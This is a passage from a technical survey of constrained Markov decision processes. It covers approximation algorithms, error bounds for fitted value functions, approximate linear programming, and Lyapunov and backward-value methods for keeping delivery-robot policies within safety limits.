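The theorem assumes that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are Lipschitz continuous in the state, meaning they change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in position. The multiples and the length of the interval must be at most polynomial in the size of the problem. If the corridor has length 1, rewards and costs are at most 1, and all three multiples are 1, a ten-step problem with ε = 0.1 needs about 600 grid positions. For almost-sure constraints, the number of positions also depends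 on the smallest non-zero transition probability, because the worst case includes even very unlikely transitions without weighting them by their probability.

The continuous result covers expectation, almost-sure and anytime constraints. McMahan does not list chance constraints, probably because the cost of failure jumps from 0 to 1 when the total crosses the budget, which violates the continuity assumption.

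For larger state spaces, McMahan suggests replacing the table of budgets with a fitted function that predicts the budget for each next state. He compared this version with his own algorithm and a textbook FPTAS on knapsack problems. All three earned high rewards. The fitted version was generally the fastest and the FPTAS the slowest. The FPTAS always stayed within the budget, his algorithm almost always did, and the fitted version had the worst violations. The evidence is limited because each action in a knapsack problem leads to only one next state, so the test did not involve dividing a budget among branches.

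### When few states share successors

Majid Khonji's 2023 preprint, *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs*, restricts the structure of the problem and considers only deterministic policies that depend only on the state and the time step. The policy it finds earns at least (1 − ε) times the best value and stays fully within a limit on either expected cost or the probability of failure.

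Failure here has a narrower meaning than overspending a budget. Each state s has its own probability of failure r(s), which might be high at the edge of a cliff, and the constraint limits the probability of ever failing. From state s onwards, this probability is

F(s) = r(s) + (1 − r(s)) Σ p(s′ | s, a) F(s′).

Unlike Xu and Mannor's constraint, the formula does not depend on a running total of past costs. Ordinary dynamic programming can therefore find the safest policy, and if that policy does not meet the limit, no policy can. If failure means running out of charge, the state must include the charge level, which may make the number of states very large.

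Khonji's algorithm keeps a table of the least cost or risk of earning each rounded amount of reward from each state. This causes a problem when two states share a successor. Suppose the hill and flat districts both lead to the same bridge. The best plan might require a reward of 10 from the bridge onwards after the hill district, but only 6 after the flat one. The table entries for 10 and 6 may have different actions, but the policy can have only one action for the bridge at that time step.

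If no two states share successors, this conflict cannot arise. Khonji assumes only that transitions are local, meaning that each state can share future states with at most a constant number of others at the same time step. The algorithm groups states that share future states and tracks a reward target for each one. With ten steps and ε = 0.1, the simplest version uses up to about 3,300 reward levels for each state, so a group of two states can have about 11 million combinations of targets, and a group of three about 36 billion.

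Few navigation problems have this structure, because different routes usually lead to the same places. Without shared successors, the states form a tree. If the robot has four actions with two possible outcomes each, the tree has about a billion states at the tenth step, so a running time that is polynomial in the number of states may still be impractical.

McMahan's 2024 algorithm handles expectation constraints without this assumption, because its policies keep track of the reward they must still collect and can take different actions at the same bridge. Khonji's result is still relevant when the policy must not have such a memory. However, the preprint only sketches the proof for groups of more than one state. For each set of reward targets, its algorithm keeps the plan with the lowest total risk across the group, and the sketch does not justify this choice when the robot is much more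 likely to be in one of the states than another. The preprint reports no experiments.

### Remembering where the run began

Memory also matters under subprocess constraints, which apply after every history. In an example adapted from Gan and Mandal, the robot starts beside a school or in a warehouse yard, with equal probability. Both lead to a loading bay, where the robot can wait or do a job with a reward and a cost of 1. The limit on expected future cost is 0 beside the school and 1 in the yard and the loading bay.

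A stationary policy that ever does the job at the bay violates the limit beside the school, so every feasible stationary policy earns no reward. Letting the policy depend on the time step does not help, because the robot always reaches the bay at the same step. A policy that remembers where the robot started can choose to do the job only on runs that began in the yard. This policy satisfies every limit and earns γ/2, or 0.45 if γ = 0.9.

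Gan and Mandal show that a policy needs to remember only two numbers instead of the whole history. For each state, their method, value-set iteration, computes the set of all pairs of expected reward and expected cost that a feasible policy can achieve from that state. For this example, with γ = 0.9, the sets are as follows.

| Place | Limit | Achievable pairs (reward, cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Loading bay | 1 | All points on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) |
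| Beside the school | 0 | Only (0, 0) |
| Warehouse yard | 1 | All points on the line from (0, 0) to (0.9, 0.9) |

The pairs between the endpoints come from doing the job with some probability. The sets for the school and the yard are the set for the bay multiplied by γ, without the pairs that exceed the local limit. Averaging the best pair for each start, (0, 0) and (0.9, 0.9), gives (0.45, 0.45).

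In general, a pair v is achievable from state s if its cost is at most θ(s), the limit for that state, and if there are action probabilities π(a) and achievable pairs w(a, s′) for the possible next states such that

v = Σ π(a) [ (r(s, a), c(s, a)) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) w(a, s′) ],

where the outer sum runs over the actions and the inner one over the next states.

### A policy computed on demand

Once the sets are known, the robot picks the pair with the highest reward at the start and uses it as a target. At each step it solves a linear programme for the action probabilities and for a new target in each possible next state. It then acts, observes its new state and adopts the target for that state. Gan and Mandal keep the problem linear by treating each product of an unknown probability and an unknown target as a single unknown, since these products would otherwise make it non-linear.

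In the example, the target of (0.45, 0.45) becomes (0, 0) beside the school and (0.9, 0.9) in the yard. At the bay, a robot that came from the school has a target of (0, 0) and waits, while one that came from the yard has a target of (1, 1) and does the job. The cost part of the target works much like McMahan's artificial budget, except that it may never exceed the limit for the current state.

An engineer can find out what the policy would do after a particular history by replaying that history from the start and solving one linear programme per step. This takes time polynomial in the length of the history.

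### Why the usual convergence proof fails

Because the sets are initially unknown, the algorithm starts with sets that are certainly too large and repeatedly applies the formula for v above, removing pairs that the formula no longer produces. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, every discounted total lies between −10 and 10, so each state's set starts with every pair of numbers in that range.

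The ordinary Bellman recursion is a contraction, meaning that each pass shrinks the error by a fixed factor, so it has only one solution and repeated passes converge to it from any starting point. The update on sets is not a contraction. If every set is empty, the update has no pairs to build on and returns empty sets again. Empty sets are therefore always a solution, even when feasible policies exist, and an algorithm that started from them would never find those policies.

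Convergence can also be slow when a limit is almost achievable. Suppose a state has one action, which costs 1 and leads back to the same state. At γ = 0.9 its total discounted cost is 10, so no policy can satisfy a limit of 9.99. The exact iteration takes 73 passes to establish this, because until then the set still contains costs just below the limit. With a limit of 9.9999 it takes 116 passes.

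Gan and Mandal's proof instead uses monotonicity: enlarging the sets at the next states never shrinks the set at the current state. Because the first sets contain every achievable pair, so do all later ones. Each pass also returns sets inside the previous ones, so the sets shrink towards a limit. That limit is a solution of the update, and the target-following policy achieves every pair in any bounded solution. The limit therefore contains exactly the achievable pairs.

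### From convergence to polynomial time

The exact sets are polygons, and the number of sides can grow exponentially from pass to pass. Gan and Mandal therefore use a grid and expand each set slightly outwards, so that rounding never removes an achievable pair. If the policy may lose ε of reward and exceed each limit by η, the grid spacing is

(1 − γ) × min(ε, η/2).

Each step of the policy misses its target by at most one grid spacing. Because later errors are discounted, the total error is at most the spacing divided by 1 − γ, which is at most ε. The cost part of a target can also be one grid spacing above the limit, so the formula uses η/2.

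The grid also ensures that the algorithm stops, because each pass before the last removes at least one grid point. For a fixed discount factor, the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε and 1/η. If the set for the starting state ends up empty, no policy satisfies the original limits.

The worst-case bound is still very large. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.2, the spacing is 0.01 and each state has about 4 million grid points. For 20 states, the algorithm might need 80 million passes, with 80 million linear programmes to solve in each. At γ = 0.99, the grid has 10,000 times as many points.

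To avoid testing every grid point, the implementation starts with a small polygon inside the set and searches beyond each side for more grid points until none are left to add. Gan and Mandal report results for one problem with 4 states and 5 actions, on which the algorithm converged after 37 passes. They also show the sets shrinking as the cost limit falls. The small number of passes suggests that the worst-case bound may be very loose, but they give no running times or comparisons with other methods, and results on one tiny problem are weak evidence about larger ones.

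A second type of cost would turn the pairs into triples and, with the same spacing, raise the number of grid points for each state from 4 million to 8 billion. Value-set iteration therefore has the same exponential dependence on the number of constraints as McMahan's algorithm.

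## Error bounds when value functions are fitted rather than tabulated

The algorithms described so far store at least one number for every state. A robot that works in 20 places and can carry any subset of 30 parcels has about 21 billion states, and adding budgets or reward targets to the state increases that number. For problems of this size, designers usually fit a formula, such as a neural network, to the values instead of storing them in a table. The formula rarely matches every value exactly, and an error in one state can affect decisions in many others.

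### How small errors grow

Approximate value iteration applies the Bellman recursion repeatedly and fits a formula to the result of each pass. Suppose each fit is wrong by at most e in any state. The next pass multiplies that error by at most the discount factor γ, and its fit adds a new error of at most e, so the values end up wrong by at most e + γe + γ²e + …, which is e/(1 − γ).

The robot then takes whichever action looks best. If the values are wrong by up to d, it may overrate the action it takes by γd and underrate the best one by γd, and it can repeat this mistake at every step. The total loss is at most 2γd/(1 − γ). Substituting e/(1 − γ) for d gives the classical bound:

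loss ≤ 2γe / (1 − γ)².

The multiplier is 180 at γ = 0.9 and 19,800 at γ = 0.99. At the higher value, the bound allows an error of 0.01 per pass to cause a loss of up to 198 units of reward. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, no policy can collect more than 100 in total, so the bound gives no guarantee.

*On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) proves that this bound is tight, although many people regard it as too pessimistic for practical use. In the paper's example, a robot in a corridor of numbered places can move one place towards the exit without penalty or incur a penalty by staying, so it should always move. In pass k, the fit is e too low at place k and e too high at place k + 1. These errors build on those of earlier passes until staying at place k + 1 looks exactly as good as moving.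 If the policy breaks the tie in favour of staying, the robot stays there forever. With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the penalty far from the exit is close to 1.98 a step, which adds up to about 198 after discounting.

Each pass produces a policy that is wrong at only one place, a different one each time. Scherrer and Lesner therefore keep the policies from all passes. The robot uses the newest for its first step, the one before that for its second, and so on. In the corridor it now incurs the penalty once and then moves on. In general this reduces the bound to 2γe/(1 − γ), or 198e at γ = 0.99. A loop over only the last 100 policies gives about 312e, and a loop over the last 10 gives about 2,070e. *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (Lesner and Scherrer, 2013) extends the idea to a broader family of algorithms and shows that the improved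 bound is also tight. The method needs more memory because the robot has to store every policy in the loop.

### When an unsafe policy looks feasible

In a constrained problem, the designer also has to estimate each policy's discounted total of the quantity that the safety constraint limits, and an error in that estimate can make an unsafe policy look feasible. If each pass of the evaluation is wrong by up to e, the estimated total can be wrong by up to e/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1, so a policy with a true total of 10.9 might appear to satisfy a limit of 10.

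Searching for the best policy makes such mistakes more likely. Suppose 100 policies with high rewards all use 10.5 units, and the errors in their estimated usage are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each policy has about a 5 per cent chance of appearing to use less than 10 units, so there is about a 99 per cent chance that at least one will appear to do so and that the search will pick one that does.

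The designer can compensate by planning with a lower limit, such as 9. But it is hard to know how much to subtract, because e is the largest error across all 21 billion states, which are too many to check.

### Approximate linear programming

Another approach avoids repeated fitting by solving for the weights all at once. The optimal values V(s) of an unconstrained MDP are the solution of a linear programme:

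minimise Σ ρ(s) V(s)
subject to V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a,

where ρ(s) is a positive weight for each state. The constraints require each value to be at least what any action can achieve, and the optimal values are the smallest ones that satisfy them all. This is the dual of the linear programme over occupancy measures.

Approximate linear programming, which Schweitzer and Seidmann proposed in 1985, replaces V(s) with w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s). The designer chooses the basis functions φᵢ, and the programme finds the weights wᵢ. For the delivery robot, the designer might use one basis function for each place, one for each parcel and a constant. The programme then has 51 unknowns instead of 21 billion.

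De Farias and Van Roy showed in 2003 that the average error of the fitted values, weighted by ρ, is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest error of the best possible fit. Lakshminarayanan, Bhatnagar and Szepesvari (2017) restate the bound in *A Linearly Relaxed Approximate Linear Program for Markov Decision Processes*. The best fit may violate some constraints, but adding a large enough constant b to it fixes this, because the left side of each constraint rises by b and the right side by only γb. A constant of (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ) is enough, and the raised fit is then within 2ε/(1 − γ) of the optimal values. Every function that satisfies the constraints is at least as large as the optimal values, and the programme minimises the weighted average over these functions, so the average error of its solution can't be larger than that of the raised fit.

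At γ = 0.99, a basis that fits to within 0.01 gives an average error of at most 2 in the estimated values. The 198 is a loss of reward from following the policy, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Acting on the estimated values can lose more than 2 in reward. The average error can also be small even when errors are large in states with little weight. If a dangerous state has a weight of one in a thousand, the bound allows an error of 2,000 there.

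Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual*, add that the bound is useless if the basis fits poorly. They also note that the weights are hard to choose. Ideally, the weights would match how often the final policy visits each state, which the designer does not know in advance.

A limit on expected cost adds only one unknown, a multiplier λ ≥ 0. The designer replaces r(s, a) with r(s, a) − λc(s, a), adds λB to the objective, and optimises over λ and the weights together. If ρ is the distribution of starting states and randomised policies are allowed, the programme's optimal value is at least the best feasible value and at most 2ε/(1 − γ) above it, where ε is now the error of the best fit at the optimal λ. This follows from the argument above and strong duality, but is not a theorem in either paper. The designer can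 use the optimal value to estimate how much reward is possible within the limit, but the policy that looks best under the fitted values may still exceed it.

*Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (Haskell and Jain, 2012) shows that the exact linear programme can also handle limits on a whole distribution. For example, a designer could require that the robot's energy use exceed every threshold by no more, on average, than an existing vehicle's does. Each threshold adds one linear constraint on the occupancy measure, and a function that penalises different levels of use replaces the single multiplier. The limit applies to the distribution of use over individual steps, so it does not cap the total for any one run.

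### Too many constraints

The delivery robot's programme has only 51 unknowns, but with four actions it still has about 86 billion constraints. At most 51 of those constraints are needed to determine the solution, but finding which ones is difficult.

De Farias and Van Roy suggested in 2004 keeping only a random sample of the constraints. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues object that the guarantee assumes an idealised sampling distribution, which depends on how often the optimal policy visits each state. The bound gets worse as the distribution actually used moves further from the idealised one, and nobody controls how large that difference is. Dropping constraints can also leave the programme with no finite solution.

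They instead replace the constraints with a small number of weighted sums of them, such as one sum for each district. Their bound has no mismatch term. They recommend choosing a few representative states so that every other state's features, scaled by a fixed factor, are a positive combination of the representatives' features. Several popular kinds of basis function allow this, but it further restricts the designer's choice.

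Some problems have enough structure to avoid the difficulty. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) considers an administrator who maintains a ring of computers. Each computer either works or has failed, so a ring of 133 computers has about 10⁴⁰ states. However, each computer's next condition depends only on its current condition, that of one neighbour and whether the administrator reboots it.

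A constraint holds in every state if and only if its largest violation is zero or less. If each basis function involves a single computer, the violation is a sum of terms that each involve two neighbouring computers. One can therefore maximise over one computer at a time, looking only at its two neighbours and recording the result for each of their possible conditions. This takes about eight constraints per computer, or roughly a thousand for each action, instead of 10⁴⁰. The smaller programme has exactly the same solution, and Guestrin and colleagues report experiments on problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states.

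The reduction works less well when many variables affect one another directly, because each elimination then involves many combinations of their values. Guestrin and colleagues treat problems without cost limits, but their method should also handle a limit on expected cost if the cost, like the reward, is a sum of local terms, since the penalised reward then has the same structure.

### Fitting the visits instead of the values

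Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues fit the occupancy measure instead. They write the visits to each state and action as a weighted sum of d features, set any negative numbers to zero, and obtain a policy by division, as in the exact method. The amount of computation depends on d and the permitted error but not on the number of states. However, the method requires a known model in which certain sums over states are quick to compute, as when each state has only a few possible predecessors.

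Their guarantee compares the policy with others in the same family, so it remains informative even when the features are poor. Each policy in the family is scored by adding its loss to a penalty for how badly its fitted visits violate the flow equations, and the chosen policy's loss is close to the lowest such score. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues criticise an earlier version of this method for assuming that, under every policy, the robot's starting point soon stops affecting where it is likely to be. They estimate that the earlier version needs computation of order 1/ε⁴, so halving the error ε multiplies the computation by 16.

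Adding a cost limit to this programme as one more linear constraint is easy, but the resulting policy might not be safe. If the fitted visits break the flow equations, they differ from the visits the policy actually makes. For example, they may include trips from the depot to the hill district but no use of the costly road between them. The programme would then underestimate the policy's cost. The published guarantee does not cover this case, because the paper deals only with unconstrained problems.

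### Grids for continuous states

When a state is continuous, such as a position and a speed, a designer can cover the state space with a grid and solve the smaller problem exactly. Earlier work on constrained problems showed that the best value on the grid converges to the true one, but did not show that the grid's policy is safe in the original problem. *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Saldi, 2018) proves that the policy can be safe there.

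Each grid point represents the states closest to it, with costs and transition probabilities averaged over them. Linear programming finds the best policy for the grid, and in every state the robot follows that policy's rule for the nearest grid point. Averaging can hide a high-cost state, so Saldi plans with slightly lower limits. If the grid is fine enough, the policy then satisfies the true limits and is close to optimal.

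The theorem assumes that the states and actions are bounded, that costs vary continuously, and that some policy stays strictly inside every limit. Convergence of the best value also requires that nearby states lead to nearby next states. The result about policies needs the stronger condition that the next-state distributions from nearby states overlap almost completely. A robot that always moves exactly one metre fails this condition, because it lands at 3.00 metres from 2.00 and at 3.01 from 2.01, and these two distributions do not overlap. Random wheel slip with a smooth distribution would fix this. A battery gauge that subtracts a known amount at each step has the same problem, so the theorem does not directly cover a state that includes the remaining charge.

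If costs and transition probabilities also change at a bounded rate as the state changes, the error shrinks in proportion to (1/n)^(1/d), where n is the number of grid points and d is the number of state variables. Halving the error takes 8 times as many points with three variables and about 1,000 times as many with ten.

The error bound also depends on the safety margin. Saldi measures total costs as averages per step. If these lie between 0 and 1 and some policy stays inside every limit by 0.1, the multipliers are at most 20. To get within 0.06 of the optimum, the designer lowers each limit by 0.001 and needs at least (1,000H)ᵈ grid points, where d is the number of variables. H depends on how quickly costs and transition probabilities change, and it grows as the discount factor approaches 1. With H = 1, two variables require at least a million points and three require at least a billion.

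### Learning from recorded data

*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) combines fitted dynamic programming with a Lagrangian method. The algorithm learns from a fixed set of records, each with a state, an action, the resulting costs and the next state. The records may come from people or programs that violated the constraints. The objective is also a cost, such as travel time, which the algorithm minimises.

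Each round begins with a multiplier for every constraint. Fitted Q-iteration looks for the policy with the lowest penalised cost. For every record, it adds the observed penalised cost to γ times the lowest predicted cost from the next state, then fits a function to these totals, and repeats this many times with the new predictions. Fitted Q-evaluation then estimates the policy's main cost and each constraint cost in the same way, but uses the predicted cost of the action the policy would take next instead of the lowest predicted cost. The algorithm raises the multipliers of constraints the policy violates and starts another round. It returns a mixture of all the policies, so the constraint limits hold only on average over the random draw of a policy, as with the older Lagrangian methods.

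The sum of the multipliers may not exceed a cap M. If the mixture exceeds a limit by v, multipliers of this size can add Mv to its penalised cost. The loop stops only when changing the multipliers or the policy could improve the score by no more than ω in total. Apart from estimation errors, Mv is therefore at most ω plus the difference in main cost between the best feasible policy and the mixture. If that difference is at most 10, ω is 0.1 and M is 100, the violation is at most about 0.1. (The theorem as printed has a term that does not vanish as M grows, apparently because it uses a bound on all the costs where the main cost alone would do.)

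Estimation errors can be much larger. At γ = 0.99, the theorem for evaluating a single policy multiplies the statistical error of a fit by about 1,000, and the theorem for finding the best policy multiplies it by about 2 million. Checking whether a given policy is safe is therefore much easier than finding a good one. In the combined guarantee, M also multiplies the error in the main cost. With M = 100, the factor is about 100 million at γ = 0.99 and about 94,000 at γ = 0.9.

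All these factors also include the square root of a coverage coefficient, which measures how much more often some policy could visit a situation than it appears in the records. If a road appears in one record in a thousand and a policy could spend half its time there, the ratio is 500. The coefficient can be very large. Random data collection would take about a billion attempts to open a combination lock with 30 binary settings, and Le and colleagues confirm that both fitted methods need exponentially many records on such problems.

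The combined guarantee also assumes that applying the Bellman recursion to any function in the chosen family gives another function in the family. This is stronger than requiring the family to contain the correct value function. Le and colleagues argue that a sufficiently rich family will come close to satisfying the assumption, but acknowledge that in general nobody can estimate the remaining error.

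The method nevertheless did well in two simulated tests. On an 8 × 8 grid with holes, it learned from 5,000 recorded runs and kept the chance of falling into a hole below the 10 per cent limit. In a car-racing game with 96 × 96 pixel images, it learned from about 94,000 recorded steps under two constraints, on braking and on distance from the centre of the lane. The first few mixtures broke the braking limit, but later ones satisfied both constraints. A simpler method that used the same multipliers without the loop did not reach acceptable levels on the constraints. Fitted evaluation was also much more accurate than three established alternatives on the racing task. These results suggest that the method can work where its assumptions are impossible to check, but two simulations are not enough to certify a policy.

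### Zero duality gap and the problem inside it

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that strong duality holds for constrained reinforcement learning even though the problem is not convex in the policy. The theorem assumes that every randomised policy is available. Like other strong duality results, it also requires a policy that stays strictly inside the limits. The designer can then solve a convex problem over the multipliers, with only one multiplier per constraint.

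A duality gap can return when a neural network or another restricted family represents the policy. Suppose the robot passes two junctions that look identical to its camera, so its network takes the fast road with the same probability p at both. Each fast road uses half a unit of charge, and the robot receives a reward of 1 only if it takes both. Its expected reward is p² and its expected charge use is p. If expected charge use may not exceed 0.5, the best choice is p = 0.5, with an expected reward of 0.25. But for any multiplier λ ≥ 0, the score p² − λ(p − 0.5) is highest at p = 0 or p = 1. This highest score is smallest when λ = 1, where it is 0.5, twice the best expected reward the network can achieve within the limit.

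A robot that remembers its first choice can close this gap by taking both fast roads on half of its runs and neither on the rest. A mixture that draws p = 0 or p = 1 at the start of each run can also close it, which is why Le and colleagues allow mixtures.

For sufficiently rich families, the 2019 paper proves that the gap is small. A standard calculation gives an idea of its size. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total difference of ε in every state, the gap is at most

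ε (r_max + λ c_max) / (1 − γ)²,

where r_max and c_max are the largest reward and cost of a step and λ is the best multiplier for the network. With ε = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and the other three numbers equal to 1, this is 20, when no policy can earn more than 100. A network may therefore have to be very flexible before the bound is useful.

Constrained learning may be hard even when the duality gap is zero. For each multiplier, the designer still has to find the best policy for an ordinary MDP with a penalised reward, and according to the paper, this step may be intractable. The theorem shows that a limit on expected cost adds little to the difficulty of that problem.

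Kane and colleagues proved in 2022 that finding a near-optimal policy can be computationally hard even when the optimal values are exactly a weighted sum of a few known features. Their result holds for problems with no constraints, no randomness in the transitions and a fixed number of actions. A polynomial-time algorithm for all such problems would imply that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP, which most experts consider very unlikely. Constrained problems are at least as hard, because they include the unconstrained ones as cases where the limit is set too high to have any effect.

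This also helps explain why the constraints in approximate linear programming are so hard to handle. When the optimal values are exactly a weighted sum of the features, ε is 0 and the full programme finds them. Solving that programme quickly for every such problem would contradict the hardness result. To avoid this difficulty, Guestrin and colleagues assume local structure, while Le and colleagues assume good coverage, a closed family of functions and a regression method that finds the best fit.

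More recent guarantees for neural-network policies rely on similar assumptions. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) analyses a method that alternates between policy and multiplier updates and returns one of its policies at random. On average over that draw, both the loss of reward and the constraint violation are small, up to an error that depends on the family of policies and that more computation does not remove. The guarantee also requires a safety margin. With rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.99 and a margin of 0.1 in total discounted cost, the range of multipliers to search extends to at least 4,000.

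## Safety guarantees proved for policies during optimisation

The search for a Lagrange multiplier may try many policies that violate the safety limit before it finds one that satisfies it. This is harmless in a simulator, but a robot learning on real roads has to drive under each of those policies. Several methods therefore start from a feasible policy and aim to keep every later one feasible by replacing the limit on the whole run with conditions that are easier to check at each update.

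### Two changes that are safe only separately

Suppose the robot crosses two junctions on every run. At each one it can take a slow road, which uses 2 units of charge, or a fast road, which uses 5. The fast road earns 8 more than the slow one at the first junction and 4 more at the second. The limit on expected use is 7 units, and the current policy takes both slow roads and uses 4.

Switching to the fast road at either junction alone raises the total to 7, which is within the limit. Switching at both raises it to 10, which exceeds the limit. An algorithm that compares each change with the current policy, one state at a time, would accept both changes. The best policy takes the fast road only at the first junction and earns 8 more than the current one. To reach it without breaking the limit, an algorithm has to choose how to divide the 3 spare units between the junctions.

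### One linear condition per state

In control theory, a Lyapunov function is a quantity, such as energy, that a system steadily loses as it runs. Engineers use such functions to prove facts about a whole run by checking single steps. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to limits on expected cost. They assign each state s a number L(s) that is at most B at the start and 0 at the end of the run. A policy π satisfies the local condition if, in every state,

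Σ π(a | s) [ c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) L(s′) ] ≤ L(s),

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. (In the paper costs depend only on the state, but the argument is the same.) Applying the inequality again at the next state, and so on to the end of the run, shows that the expected cost from s is at most L(s). The expected cost from the start is therefore at most B.

Once L is known, each condition is linear in the action probabilities of a single state. Dynamic programming can then choose the best permitted probabilities in each state separately, which it can't do with the original limit.

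The method builds L from a feasible baseline policy. L(s) is the baseline's expected cost from s onwards, plus an allowance for each state it will visit. The allowances, weighted by expected visits, must not exceed the spare budget in total. In the example, an allowance of 1.5 at each junction gives L = 3.5 at the second junction and L = 7 at the first. The robot may then take each fast road with probability one half, which uses exactly 7 units on average.

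Chow and colleagues choose the allowances with the largest sum, which puts the whole allowance on the state with the fewest expected visits. If the baseline reached some street on only one run in a hundred, 3 spare units would become an allowance of 300 units there. A limit on average cost permits this because 300 units on one run in a hundred average 3 units per run. A simpler version gives every state the same allowance, equal to the spare budget divided by the expected length of a run.

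### Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration

Safe policy iteration repeatedly computes L from the current policy, evaluates that policy's reward, and picks in each state the best action probabilities that satisfy the local condition. The current policy always satisfies its own condition, so the update has at least one solution and the reward cannot fall. The new policy's expected cost is at most the value of L at the start state, so the policy is feasible and can serve as the next baseline.

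Safe value iteration updates L after every pass of the Bellman recursion, without fully evaluating each policy. Chow and colleagues prove that safe policy iteration and safe value iteration both keep every policy feasible and converge, although the convergence proof for policy iteration needs small extra terms to break ties. With a known model, a first feasible policy is easy to find by using ordinary dynamic programming to minimise the constraint cost alone.

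Neither method is guaranteed to reach the best policy. In the two-junction example with equal allowances, the robot takes each fast road half the time after the first update and earns 6 more than under the baseline. This uses up the spare charge, so all later allowances are zero and the policy never changes again. If the whole allowance goes to one junction, the robot earns 8 more or 4 more, depending on the junction. Maximising the sum of the allowances does not determine which junction should get the allowance, since the robot visits each junction once.

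The paper does prove optimality for an idealised L, provided that the baseline is already close to the best policy. If T is the maximum length of a run, c_max is the largest cost of a step and C(π₀) is the baseline's expected cost, the two policies may differ in any state by at most

(B − C(π₀)) / (2T² c_max),

and a second condition may tighten this further. The difference is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities. In the two-junction example the bound is 3 / (2 × 4 × 5) = 0.075, while the baseline and the best policy differ by 1 at the first junction.

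On the paper's test problem, where T is 200, the cost of a step is at most 1 and the limit is 5, the bound is at most about 0.00006. Two deterministic policies differ by 1 in any state where they choose different actions, so a deterministic baseline would have to be identical to a deterministic optimum to satisfy the bound. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify because it requires a good estimate of the distance to an unknown policy. They describe the theorem as the first they know of to connect optimal CMDP policies with Bellman's principle, although Chong, Miller and Adaska had already proved a form of that principle for constrained problems.

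### The grid-world tests

The test problem is a 25 × 25 grid with obstacles that the robot can drive through but should avoid. Reaching the destination adds 1,000 to the reward and each move subtracts 1. Each move has a 5 per cent chance of going to a random neighbouring cell instead. The robot may hit at most 5 obstacles on average in a run of up to 200 steps. Chow and colleagues varied the share of cells with obstacles from 0 to 50 per cent and averaged the results over 20 trials.

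Safe policy iteration found feasible policies with good rewards at every obstacle density. Safe value iteration also stayed feasible. Its reward was close to optimal when there were few obstacles, but numerical problems reduced it when there were many. A Lagrangian method was near-optimal in most settings but began to violate the safety constraint as obstacles became more common.

In tests, two older ways of keeping policies safe hardly improved on the cautious starting policy. One divides the limit on obstacle hits equally among the steps. With 5 permitted hits and 200 steps, the expected number of hits at any step may be at most 0.025. The robot can therefore almost never choose to cross an obstacle, even when a single crossing would save a long detour and the overall limit would allow five.

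On a larger grid of 60 × 60 cells, each round of policy updates took about 25 seconds. Safe policy iteration needed about 60 rounds, or 25 minutes, and safe value iteration needed about 200 rounds, or 83 minutes. The exact linear programme took more than 158 minutes, but it found the optimal policy. The programme has only 14,400 variables, and most of its equations involve few of them, so a different solver might change this comparison considerably.

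For problems with an unknown model, Chow and colleagues train neural networks to predict reward, cost and the remaining length of the run, and use the same allowance in every state. They tested this version on the smaller grid, with limits of 1 and 5 hits and with either the robot's position or an image of the map as input. Training began from a randomised policy, and once the algorithm had found a safe policy, all later ones were safe. However, the proof no longer applies, because the algorithm can accept an unsafe policy if a network underestimates its cost.

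### Estimating the cost already incurred

Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, avoid constructing a Lyapunov function. An ordinary value function predicts the cost still to come from a state. A backward value function estimates the average cost that the robot has incurred by the time it reaches that state. The local condition is

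expected cost so far + expected cost to come − cost of the present state ≤ B.

The subtraction is necessary because both estimates include the present state.

A program can learn the backward values from ordinary runs. After each step, it moves the estimate for the new state towards the new state's cost plus the estimate for the previous state. This is the usual sampling update with time reversed.

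Sauté RL also tracks past cost, but it records the actual total for the current run, whereas a backward value is an average over all runs that reach the state. Suppose half the runs that reach a bridge have used 1 unit of charge and half have used 9. The backward value is 5, and the policy treats all these runs alike. Using backward values avoids an extra state variable, but it can keep only the average cost within the limit.

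The condition also excludes some problems that have feasible policies. In the earlier coin-toss example, the northern job always uses 8 units of charge and the limit on the average is 6, so no policy satisfies the condition in the north. The robot can still meet the overall limit by using less charge in the south.

### Small steps as the source of safety

In the two-junction example, both fast roads satisfy the condition. At the first junction, nothing has been used yet, the fast road uses 5 units, and the old policy would use 2 more later. At the second junction, the old policy has already used 2, and the fast road uses 5. Each total is 7, but the new policy takes both fast roads and uses 10.

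Satija and colleagues therefore prove that the next policy is feasible only when the update is small. The action probabilities in any state may change by at most

(B − C(π)) / (2T² c_max),

where π is now the current policy. This is the same expression as in the Lyapunov optimality theorem, but here it limits the distance between successive policies. In the example, the probability of each fast road can rise by 0.075 in the first update, which increases expected use from 4 to 4.45 units. Each later update uses up 15 per cent of the remaining spare charge, so the policy approaches the limit without reaching it.

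The small step alone guarantees feasibility. A change of size D in the action probabilities can raise the expected cost by at most D × T c_max at each of T steps, or D T² c_max in total. The permitted D keeps this increase within half of the spare budget, whatever the backward values are. This argument is not in the paper, but it suggests that the backward condition matters mainly when steps are larger than the theorem allows.

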